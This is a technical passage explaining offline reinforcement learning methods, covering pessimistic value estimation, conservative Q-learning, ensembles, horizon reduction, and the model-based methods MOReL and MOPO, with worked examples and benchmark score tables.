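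If the data cover the best policy's trajectories well, the shortfall is at most of the order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$. With the same 10 features and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls below 20, the largest possible shortfall, only after 400,000 recorded sequences. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the shortfall shrinks with more data than to how large it will be.

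The data may come from any behaviour policy, even one an adversary chose, but they must come from the environment where the new policy will act and contain that environment's true rewards. Measurements from an instrument that always reads too high break this condition. The features must also describe the problem correctly.

The most demanding assumption is that the margin is valid, meaning that with a stated probability, such as 99%, it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. Linear regression provides a formula for such a margin. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare pointed out in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) that the only valid margin anyone could then compute for a neural network was the trivial one, which assumes the largest possible error. They noted that some methods use ensembles instead, but saw no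 good theoretical basis for this.

### Why a single overestimate can be so costly

Buckman and colleagues also proved a result that applies to any learned objective, with or without a sequence of decisions. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the learned one, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the option with the highest learned score. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\le \inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big).$$

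The infimum is small if there is at least one good option that the model does not underestimate by much, and a few expert demonstrations can be enough to ensure this. The supremum is small only if the model does not greatly overestimate any option, which requires information about every option.

Their own bandit is more extreme than the one above. One action has an average reward of 0.99 and 10,000 trials in the data, while 999 others have an average reward of 0.01 and one trial each. The probability that at least one of the 999 trials returned 1 is 99.996%, so the greedy rule almost always chooses one of the worse actions. They argue that longer tasks are similar, because choosing a policy is like choosing one action from an enormous set. A grid of 64 squares with four possible moves from each has $4^{64}$ fixed policies, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Most of them are bad and have little data,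 so a policy that scores well by mistake is probably a bad one.

Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same. The largest overestimate shrinks, but the underestimate of the good option grows by the same amount. The amount subtracted has to be larger for some options than for others.

This also lets us compare pessimistic value iteration with methods that penalize distance from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues showed that such a penalty amounts to assuming the largest possible uncertainty about any departure from the recorded behaviour. The penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. In their grid experiments, the uncertainty penalty worked best, while the distance penalty did somewhat better than imitation but did not approach the optimum as the dataset grew.

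With neural networks, they could test only the distance-based penalty. It generally combined the strengths of imitation and ordinary learning on four small video games. The exception was Freeway, where it barely improved on imitation even when the ordinary method learned to play almost perfectly from the same data.

### Coverage of one good policy

Theorists measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ with $C_\pi$, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. In a bandit, a policy that always takes the same action has a $C_\pi$ of 1 divided by that action's share of the records. In the 51-action example, $C_\pi$ is 1.005 for the familiar action and 10,050 for each of the others.

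In Jiang and Xie's comparison, the possible loss without pessimism grows with the square root of the largest $C_\pi$ among all policies, so the data must cover even bad policies. With pessimism, the loss relative to any chosen policy depends on that policy's own $C_\pi$. Even if the best policy is missing from the data, the learned policy should do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

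Covering every policy can be impossible. If each of 20 steps offers two actions that lead to different states, there are over a million routes, and for any dataset, a policy that follows at least one of them has a $C_\pi$ of a million or more.

A simpler rule can beat pessimism when most of the data come from an expert. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied bandits in which the best action makes up more than half of the records. The probability that the most common action is not the best one then falls exponentially with the number of records. At a share of 60% and 1,000 records, their formula limits the expected loss of picking the most common action to about one billionth. The limit for the lower confidence bound rule shrinks only as $\sqrt{C_\pi/N}$, which is about 0.04 here, ignoring constants and logarithms.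 But the most common action can be a very bad choice when the best one has a smaller share, and they proved that no single setting of the pessimistic rule's margin is optimal in both situations. For one-step decisions with at least two states, one setting is optimal for any share, up to logarithmic factors.

Good coverage is not enough if the rewards contain too little detail. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies data with one score for each whole sequence instead of a reward for each step. When the score is an unbiased measure of the total reward, a pessimistic algorithm still works, but its possible loss is larger by a factor of $H$, which the paper proves is unavoidable. When a sequence succeeds only if every step succeeds, any offline algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ sequences (about a billion for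 30 steps), even if the data cover the best policy well.

### Greedy and optimistic rules can be minimax optimal too

Recent introductions to the theory treat optimism as a mistake when no further trials are possible. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it inapplicable, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it counterproductive. Yet Xiao, Wu and colleagues had shown in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) that the usual worst-case standard gives no reason to prefer pessimism in a bandit. They considered rules that pick the action with the highest value of

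$$\bar r_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of trials of action $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero a greedy one and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one. For every $\alpha$ in the usual range of confidence margins, the worst-case loss is at most of the order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of trials of any action. No rule can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

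The worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on most of the data, because it covers both problems where the least-tried action is the best and problems where it is the worst. In the 51-action example, $n_{\min}$ is 1, so the 10,000 trials of the familiar action do not improve the guarantee. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result, because they divided each loss by the uncertainty along the best route before taking the worst case.

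The rules do differ on individual problems. A pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many trials of at least one good action. An optimistic rule does well if the data contain many trials of every action worse than some good action. The greedy rule's guarantee requires many trials of both the good action and every action worse than it. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees when chance determines which actions have many trials. With two actions, they could show only that pessimism has the better guarantee at least half the time. With ten actions, five of which have many trials, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 99.6% of the time. In simulations, pessimism also did better on a larger share of problems as the number of actions rose.

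Real datasets are not random in this way. Doctors mostly record treatments they expected to work, which should favour pessimism, whereas a record of mostly failures would favour optimism.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that no offline rule can be close to the best on every problem, although some online algorithms can, at least in the long run. An offline rule that leans towards one of two actions does extremely well when that action is better and badly when it is worse. For any offline rule, there are problems on which it loses many times more than a better-suited rule, and the ratio of their losses has no upper limit as the data grow.

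Pessimism does stand out under a more refined criterion, which divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value once it is known which action is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it can grow faster than that without limit. In the original example, the familiar action's average has a standard error of about 0.005, so the greedy rule's loss of 0.3 is about 60 times the standard error. With a million trials of that action, the loss would be about 600 times the standard error. When the other actions are worth 0.9, the standard error from a single trial of one of them is 0.3, which equals the pessimistic rule's loss.

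Under this criterion, missing a good action is a serious failure if the action is well documented in the data and a minor one if it is unfamiliar. That is reasonable if one expects the data to include good actions, but it supports pessimism much less if the best actions probably lie outside the data. Xiao and colleagues present the criterion as a description of when pessimism helps, not as proof that pessimism is always the right rule.

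Pessimism also limits how much worse a new policy can be than existing practice. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) includes a proof that, with high probability, the action with the highest lower bound falls short of the behaviour policy's average reward by at most

$$\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i n_i}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{k}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. For the 51 actions and a $\delta$ of 0.01, this is about 0.06, whether the unfamiliar actions are worth 0.3 or 0.9. The greedy rule has no such protection. When the unfamiliar actions are worth 0.3, it earns about half of what the behaviour policy earned.

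## Conservative Q-learning: penalizing the value of unfamiliar actions

Pessimistic value iteration needs an uncertainty margin at least as large as the estimation error, and nobody knew how to compute a useful one for neural networks. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that doesn't need the margin. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the Q-function to assign low values to actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. It adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm such as SAC and needs no separate model of the behaviour policy.

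### The three terms of the training objective

CQL trains the Q-function to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the target from the Bellman update and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The squared term is the ordinary prediction loss, which pulls the value of each recorded action towards its target. The term with $\mu$ pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours, whether or not the data contain them. The last term pushes up the values of recorded actions. If the policy takes an action exactly as often as the behaviour policy did, the two pushes cancel.

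In the main version of CQL, $\mu$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the push-down term becomes $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth version of the maximum. When the cleaning robot has a full battery, its network assigns a value of 5 to cleaning and 20 to the unrecorded stairs, so almost all the downward pressure falls on the stairs. Meanwhile, the push-up term raises the value of cleaning, to 6 if $\alpha$ is 1. Once the value of the stairs has fallen far below that of cleaning, the downward pressure shifts to cleaning, and its value returns to 5. The value of charging with a low battery then returns to the correct 4.5.

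The program cannot compute the sum exactly over continuous actions such as torques, so it estimates the sum at each state from ten random actions and ten actions drawn from the current policy.

### The solution for a single state

With one state and a table of values, we can solve for the result exactly. Write $\beta(a)$ for the share of the records that contain action $a$. The objective is then

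$$\sum_a\Big[\tfrac12\,\beta(a)\,(Q(a)-y(a))^2+\alpha\,(\mu(a)-\beta(a))\,Q(a)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives $\beta(a)(Q(a)-y(a))+\alpha(\mu(a)-\beta(a))=0$, and so

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

Suppose 90% of the records contain a common action and 10% contain a rare one. Let the penalized distribution $\mu$ give each action a probability of 0.5, and let $\alpha=1$. The common action's value then rises by $1-0.5/0.9=0.44$, and the rare action's value falls by $0.5/0.1-1=4$. The average value under $\mu$ falls by 1.78, while the average under the behaviour policy stays the same. Without the push-up term, the two values would fall by 0.56 and 5.

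The comparison between the two actions has shifted by 4.44, so the rare action ranks first only if it is truly better by more than that. This holds even with unlimited data, because the formula depends on the action's share of the records, not their number. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a table of values, CQL is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for distance from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues' objection to such penalties therefore applies to CQL with a fixed $\alpha$.

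In the earlier example with 10,000 trials of a familiar action and one trial of each of fifty others, a penalty weight of only 0.002 is enough for CQL to choose the familiar action, as the lower confidence bound does. If every action had 100 times as many trials and the fifty others were worth 0.9, the lower confidence bound would switch to one of them, because 100 trials would shrink its margin to about 0.2. CQL with the same weight would stay with the familiar action, because each action's share of the trials would be unchanged. A user can lower $\alpha$ as data accumulate. Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records, but they used the simpler form, without this division, in their experiments.

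### What the lower-bound theorems require

Kumar and colleagues proved two lower bounds. One covers the value of every action and applies to training without the push-up term. With high probability, for every state in the data and every action,

$$\hat Q(s,a)\le Q^\pi(s,a)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{\mu(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}\Big]+\varepsilon(s,a).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true value under policy $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the accumulated sampling error and shrinks as the number of records grows. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh $\varepsilon$, no estimate exceeds $Q^\pi$.

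The other bound covers only the policy's average value in each state. It applies to training with the push-up term when the penalized distribution is the policy itself:

$$\hat V(s)\le V^\pi(s)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,d(s_t)\Big]+\varepsilon(s),\qquad d(s)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)}.$$

The distance $d$ is never negative, and in the two-action example it is 1.78. Individual actions can still be overrated under this bound, as the common action was by 0.44. In return, the push-up term makes the policy's average less of an underestimate.

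The required $\alpha$ grows as the policy gets closer to the behaviour policy. If the policy takes the rare action 20% of the time instead of 50%, $d$ falls from 1.78 to 0.11, and $\alpha$ has to be 16 times larger to cancel the same sampling error. If the two policies match exactly, $d$ is zero and no weight is large enough. Since all states share one weight, the state that needs the largest weight determines it, and the weight is then too large elsewhere. The penalty also accumulates, so at a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1.78 in every state adds up to 178. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value is between 0 and 100, so the estimate would be below any possible true value.

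Both bounds divide by $\beta$, so the analysis assumes that penalized actions have some support in the data. The stairs have no support. If the values were stored in a table, nothing would counteract the downward push on the stairs' value, and it would fall without limit unless the program clipped it. That is the right result for the stairs, but the value of an excellent action missing from the data would fall in the same way. In a dataset of torques, hardly any two records contain exactly the same action, so almost no action has support if only exact matches count. The value of an unrecorded torque then depends on how the network generalizes from similar ones.

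Kumar and colleagues showed that the policy-average bound also holds for linear models and for an idealized neural network that takes one small gradient step per round, if $\alpha$ is chosen suitably for each. They left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work. Another of their theorems requires the policy to change slowly so that it stays close to the penalized distribution, which is why they usually set the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the Q-function's.

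A low estimate does not imply a good policy. A separate theorem limits how much worse CQL's policy can be than the behaviour policy, but not how much worse it can be than the best policy. All these results assume the recorded rewards are correct apart from random noise.

### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL on D4RL with imitation, SAC, BEAR and two versions of BRAC, another method that penalizes distance from the behaviour policy. The table shows some of the scores, with the best of the four earlier reinforcement learning methods in the third column.

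| Data | Imitation | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand twirling a pen, human data | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
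| Same task, human data plus an imitator's | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL made little difference when the data came from a single policy, but a large difference when it came from a mixture of policies. A policy that stays close to a mixture of random and expert behaviour keeps some of the random behaviour, while CQL can use the rewards to distinguish the two. No earlier method in the comparison had succeeded on the mazes, except on the smallest layout and, barely, on one medium dataset.

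One of the largest apparent gains is doubtful. For Walker2d, the published table gives each of the five comparison methods the same score on medium-replay data as on medium-expert data, which is probably a copying error. It lists 11 for imitation and 99 for CQL on the medium-expert data, whereas *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reports 90 and 108.

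CQL's lead over simpler methods is also smaller in their broader comparison. Across 15 datasets for the three running robots, CQL averages 67, TD3+BC 68, IQL 69 and imitation 50. In the mazes, CQL averages 51, well above TD3+BC's 27 but below IQL's 63. On the robot-hand tasks, CQL and imitation both average 12.

The Atari tests used records collected by Agarwal and colleagues. With a random 1% of the records, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two standard methods. On Breakout, it scored 61, compared with 11. With 10% of the records, CQL scored 269 on Breakout, compared with 151, but it did slightly worse than the better standard method on Seaquest and Asterix. Kumar and colleagues used a penalty weight of 4 for the 1% samples and 1 for the 10% samples, which fits their theory that less data calls for a larger weight.

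They also checked whether the mechanism worked as intended. On expert data from Hopper, they compared the Q-values of recorded actions with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. With BEAR, the random actions had the higher values, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher values. BEAR's restriction on the policy had left the falsely high values in the Q-function, while CQL's penalty removed them.

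### When the penalty goes too far

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) argues that CQL suppresses values even where a network could estimate them well. Its method therefore penalizes only actions that are far from every recorded one. To identify them, a second network trained to reproduce recorded actions tries to reproduce each proposed action. The method treats the action as unfamiliar if the reproduction error exceeds the average error on the dataset.

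They prove that, in linear problems, a suitable weight gives values that are still lower bounds but less pessimistic than CQL's. The proof that every action's value is bounded, up to a tolerance, makes the strong assumption that estimates are accurate within that tolerance for all actions near the data. In the 51-action example, every action has been tried, so none counts as unfamiliar by distance, but a single lucky trial can still mislead the method.

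Kim and Oh keep CQL's penalty but change the target $y$. They blend targets that follow the recorded sequence for up to five steps, whereas CQL adds one recorded reward to an estimate of the next state's value. The resulting Q-function describes a mixture of the learned policy and the behaviour policy. Since its values already lean towards recorded behaviour, a smaller penalty is enough. The method averages 83 on the 15 running-robot datasets and 66 in the mazes, compared with CQL's 67 and 51. It can do worse on low-quality data, where following the recorded actions for longer means following more bad ones.

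These gains suggest that CQL's pessimism was hurting its performance, but the right amount is hard to choose offline. Kumar and colleagues partly automated the choice of $\alpha$. Their program raises $\alpha$ when the smooth maximum of the Q-values exceeds the average Q-value of the recorded actions by more than a chosen threshold, and lowers it otherwise. In one medium-sized maze, the success rate was 53% with this procedure and 21% with $\alpha$ fixed at 5.

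The threshold still has to be tuned. At 2, the weight sometimes rose into the millions and the value estimates fell to about minus one million. At 10, estimates for some of the human demonstration data rose above plus one million. A threshold of 5 worked for those data. The team made these choices by inspecting the predicted values, without running the policies, so an offline user could do the same. A user can rule out settings that have plainly failed this way, but can't tell which of several plausible settings produces the best policy. Kim and Oh found that CQL's scores on Walker2d varied sharply with $\alpha$, and cite three earlier papers that reported the same problem.

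The best penalty weight can also depend on where the policy will operate. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies that were trained on a learned world model and then fine-tuned through practice. Pessimistic policies did better when the task stayed the same, and optimistic ones did better when its rewards and dynamics changed. The offline data contain no information about such a change, and testing every penalty weight by fine-tuning takes many runs. The paper proposes training a pool of policies with different degrees of pessimism and choosing among them during practice, but a purely offline user cannot make that choice.

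CQL did particularly badly on robot manipulation. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, gave each method 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, with a reward only for completing the task. These were the success rates in simulation, in per cent:

| Task | Imitation | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 93 |
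| Move a can to another bin | 95 | 89 | 38 |
| Place a square nut on a rod | 79 | 50 | 5 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 29 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are generous, because the researchers tested each policy throughout training and reported its best result. With 300 demonstrations by six operators of varying skill, CQL's success rate on the can task fell to 22%, while imitation still reached 86%. The researchers also built a dataset that paired a success with a failure from each starting position. The rewards should have been especially useful there, but CQL succeeded 6% of the time and imitation 64%.

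People act partly on what they did a moment ago, and Mandlekar and colleagues found that imitation improved greatly when the policy had a memory. Lack of memory doesn't explain why CQL did worse than BCQ and plain imitation, though, because they had no memory either. The use of human data doesn't fully explain the gap, since on the can task with machine-generated data, BCQ succeeded 75% of the time and CQL 1%. The study doesn't isolate the cause. Better tuning might have helped CQL, but an offline user would have the same difficulty tuning it.

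### Ensembles of value functions

Another way to get a low estimate is to train an ensemble of Q-functions and use the lowest of their values, so an action scores well only if every Q-function gives it a high value. If their errors were independent, a small ensemble would remove most of the overestimation. For 1,000 actions of equal value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring action would be overrated by about 3.2 with one Q-function, 2.0 with two and 0.1 with ten, and underrated by about 0.5 with twenty.

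Kumar and colleagues measured the actual overestimates on three Hopper datasets:

| Data | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 | −43 |
| Medium-replay | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −11 |
| Medium | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 | −7 |

Larger ensembles generally helped, but even twenty networks left very large errors, so the networks' errors were far from independent. Only CQL's estimates were below the true values on all three datasets. Removing CQL's push-up term increased the underestimates to between 23 and 157 and reduced the return on medium data from 1,866 to 1,028.

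The networks err together partly because they may learn from the same target. If the lowest estimate of the next state's value is too high, bootstrapping copies that error into every network, so their estimates agree. Ghasemipour and colleagues (2022) therefore gave each network its own targets and computed a lower confidence bound only when training the policy. EDAC (An and colleagues, 2021) adds a training term that makes the networks' values change in different directions as an action moves away from the recorded ones, so their estimates disagree sooner.

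CQL with a fixed weight penalizes a rare action even if the data describe it well. The penalty from such ensembles can instead shrink as more data bring the networks into agreement. But an ensemble misses errors that all its networks share. CQL can still counter these errors because it penalizes whatever actions the policy favours, whether or not networks disagree about them.

### More data, larger networks and longer tasks

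Most of these experiments used small networks and about a million recorded steps. In early attempts to enlarge CQL, larger networks did not improve results on Atari and sometimes made them worse. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) improved results with larger networks by using a ResNet, a type of network from image recognition, training it to predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value, and keeping the magnitude of its internal features constant.

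A single network then learned to play 40 Atari games from 400 million recorded steps. The data came from the first fifth of each original agent's training and averaged 51% of human performance. CQL reached 77.8%, while a large model trained to imitate high-scoring play reached 30.6%. These averages cover the middle half of the games. When the data included the original agents' complete records, the gap almost disappeared, with CQL at 114.1% and the imitation model at 111.8%. Conservative value learning was therefore most useful when the data contained many mediocre attempts and few good ones. Performance now rose with network size, up to 80 million parameters, though the compute needed for training limited the main experiments to one run each.

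*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended less on the quality of the value estimates than on the method for turning them into a policy and on how the policy behaved in states it first met during testing. The study favoured following the slope of the Q-function, as TD3+BC does, over weighted imitation, as in IQL, and recommended collecting data with wider coverage where possible. A better penalty on the Q-function can therefore have little effect if the values are poorly used to train the policy.

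*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enough data would let offline methods solve much longer tasks. The researchers generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated problems, including one in which a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. To remove other obstacles, they gave the policies exact object positions and tested only goals within the range of the data. They tested IQL, SAC with an imitation term, plain imitation and a method that learns without bootstrapping, but not CQL.

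None of the four methods solved all the problems, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Scores often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. The same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same source, so poor coverage probably wasn't the cause. Enlarging the network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the hardest one.

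Park and colleagues traced much of the failure to bootstrapping over many steps. They built an artificial combination lock with up to 4,096 states, in which each state has one correct action and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated faster than a version whose targets spanned 64 recorded steps. If each update adds an error of 0.01 and there is no discounting, ordinary Q-learning accumulates an error of about 41 over 4,096 updates, while the 64-step version needs only 64 updates and accumulates 0.64. These errors arose even though the data covered both actions in every state, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions would not have removed them. The penalty could even increase the error, since CQL's underestimates also accumulate over the steps of a task.

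Longer targets include the results of whatever the behaviour policy did next, so a good action is undervalued if a foolish one follows it in the record. Three methods from 2026 address this problem or the underlying build-up of errors, and all report gains on OGBench, a collection of offline tasks that includes the ones Park and colleagues used. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) replaces some of the recorded future with predictions from a learned model and limits how far ahead they reach. Its method outperformed those it was compared with across 100 tasks. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, let the program choose both an intermediate goal and the number of steps to reach it, and outperformed methods with fixed step lengths across 50 tasks.

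The newest of the three, *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, November 2026), draws several alternatives to each recorded action from a policy trained to imitate the data. If the Q-function gives the recorded action a value at least as high as the best alternative, the target continues along the recorded data. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the ordinary one-step estimate. This method avoided the failures of both one-step and fixed multi-step targets on a combination lock and outperformed earlier methods on long tasks. It still depends on the learned Q-function, so an overrated alternative can end the target too early. But the alternatives come from an imitation policy, so they should stay close to recorded behaviour.

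## MOReL and MOPO: halting or penalizing where a learned world model is uncertain

CQL lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. With a world model, an agent can instead try such actions in simulation. Engineers use supervised learning on the recorded steps to train the model to predict the next state and reward from a state and an action. The agent starts from a recorded state, and its policy picks an action. The model predicts both the reward and the next state, and the policy picks its next action from that predicted state. A sequence of these simulated steps is called a *rollout*. A standard algorithm such as SAC can learn from rollouts as if they had happened.

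Training on experience generated by a learned world model helps even without conservatism. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an existing online method that trains this way, on 12 D4RL datasets. MBPO's average score was 24, compared with 4 for SAC, which doesn't use a world model.

But training a policy inside a model cannot correct the model's errors. If the cleaning robot's world model wrongly predicts a smooth descent of the stairs and a reward at the bottom, every imagined trip down the stairs ends with that reward, and the policy learns to take them. Small errors also build up over a rollout, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard and tested them in the real simulator during training. The policies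 soon did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, but on three of the four robots their performance could drop quickly after a few hundred more updates.

### MOReL: a halting state

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) trains four networks to predict the next state, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. For any state and action, it measures the largest distance between two of their predictions:

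$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

If this disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout ends in a halting state with a large negative reward. The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded steps plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The halting reward is the lowest reward in the dataset minus a number between 30 and 200, depending on the robot.

Halting discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions only if the halting reward is low enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that also stops at uncertain steps but gives a reward of zero from then on. Zero is cautious if the agent would otherwise have earned a positive return. But in a task that penalizes energy use at every step, an agent could gain by heading for the uncertain region to end the rollout early.

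Kidambi and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealized version, which treats a state and action as known only if the model's prediction there is certain to be accurate within a stated tolerance. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first does something unknown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 200 if that happens at once, which is no guarantee at all. It is 73 if it happens after 100 steps and 1.3 after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no offline algorithm can improve on the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, a result similar to the one for pessimistic value iteration. Disagreement among four networks gives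 no such certainty about accuracy, so the practical method does not inherit the guarantee.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) lets the rollout continue but replaces each predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that at every step the penalty is at least as large as the error that a wrong prediction causes in the discounted value of the next state. A policy's total penalized reward in the model is then a lower bound on its true return. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes this total satisfies

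$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\Big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $J$ is the true return and the average is over $\pi$'s rollouts in the model. As with pessimistic value iteration, the possible loss is twice the total margin along a good policy's route.

In practice, each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a range for the next state and reward instead of a single value, and $u$ is the widest range that any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also includes randomness in the environment itself, so an action with unpredictable results is penalized even if the dataset contains many examples of it. Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial, mostly between 1 and 5. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined the same kind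 of penalty with another standard algorithm, PPO, for use on real robots.

### One rollout under both methods

Suppose the cleaning robot's model simulates a drive down a corridor, over a rug that does not appear in the data, and into a dirty room. For simplicity, both methods use the same uncertainty estimate, and rewards are not discounted. MOPO's $\lambda$ is 5. MOReL's threshold is 0.5 and its halting reward is −50.

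| Step | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Reward under MOPO | Reward under MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, corridor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, corridor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, rug | 1 | 0.8 | −3 | −50, halt |
| 4, dirty room | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | – |
| 5, dirty room | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | – |
| Total | 15 | 1.4 | 8 | −48 |

The robot could also stay and clean the corridor, which earns 2 per step with an uncertainty of 0.1. That plan is worth 10 in both the unmodified model and MOReL, but 7.5 under MOPO. The robot therefore crosses the rug under MOPO and stays in the corridor under MOReL.

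If the rug is harmless, MOPO's route across it earns 15 and MOReL's route through the corridor earns 10. If the rug jams the wheels, crossing it earns only 2. In that case, the model's estimate for crossing was 13 too high, but MOPO subtracted only 7. With $\lambda$ at 10, the penalty would have been 14, and MOPO would also have chosen the corridor.

Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty to halting because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But if the model wrongly predicted a reward of 100 in the dirty room, MOPO would cross the rug even with $\lambda$ at 10, while MOReL would still halt. Neither method helps if all the networks make the same error about the rug with high confidence.

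### Results on D4RL and on new tasks

These are some of the D4RL scores that the two teams reported, with CQL for comparison:

| Data | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 86.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 46.2 |
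| Walker2d, medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 23.5 | 36.6 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, MOReL scored highest on 5 of the 12 datasets and CQL on 3. MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four HalfCheetah datasets and lower on the other eight. Later comparisons on newer versions of the datasets give MOPO an average of 70, so the gap between the two methods is not a fixed property of penalties and halting states. Both teams tuned their methods by running policies in the real simulator.

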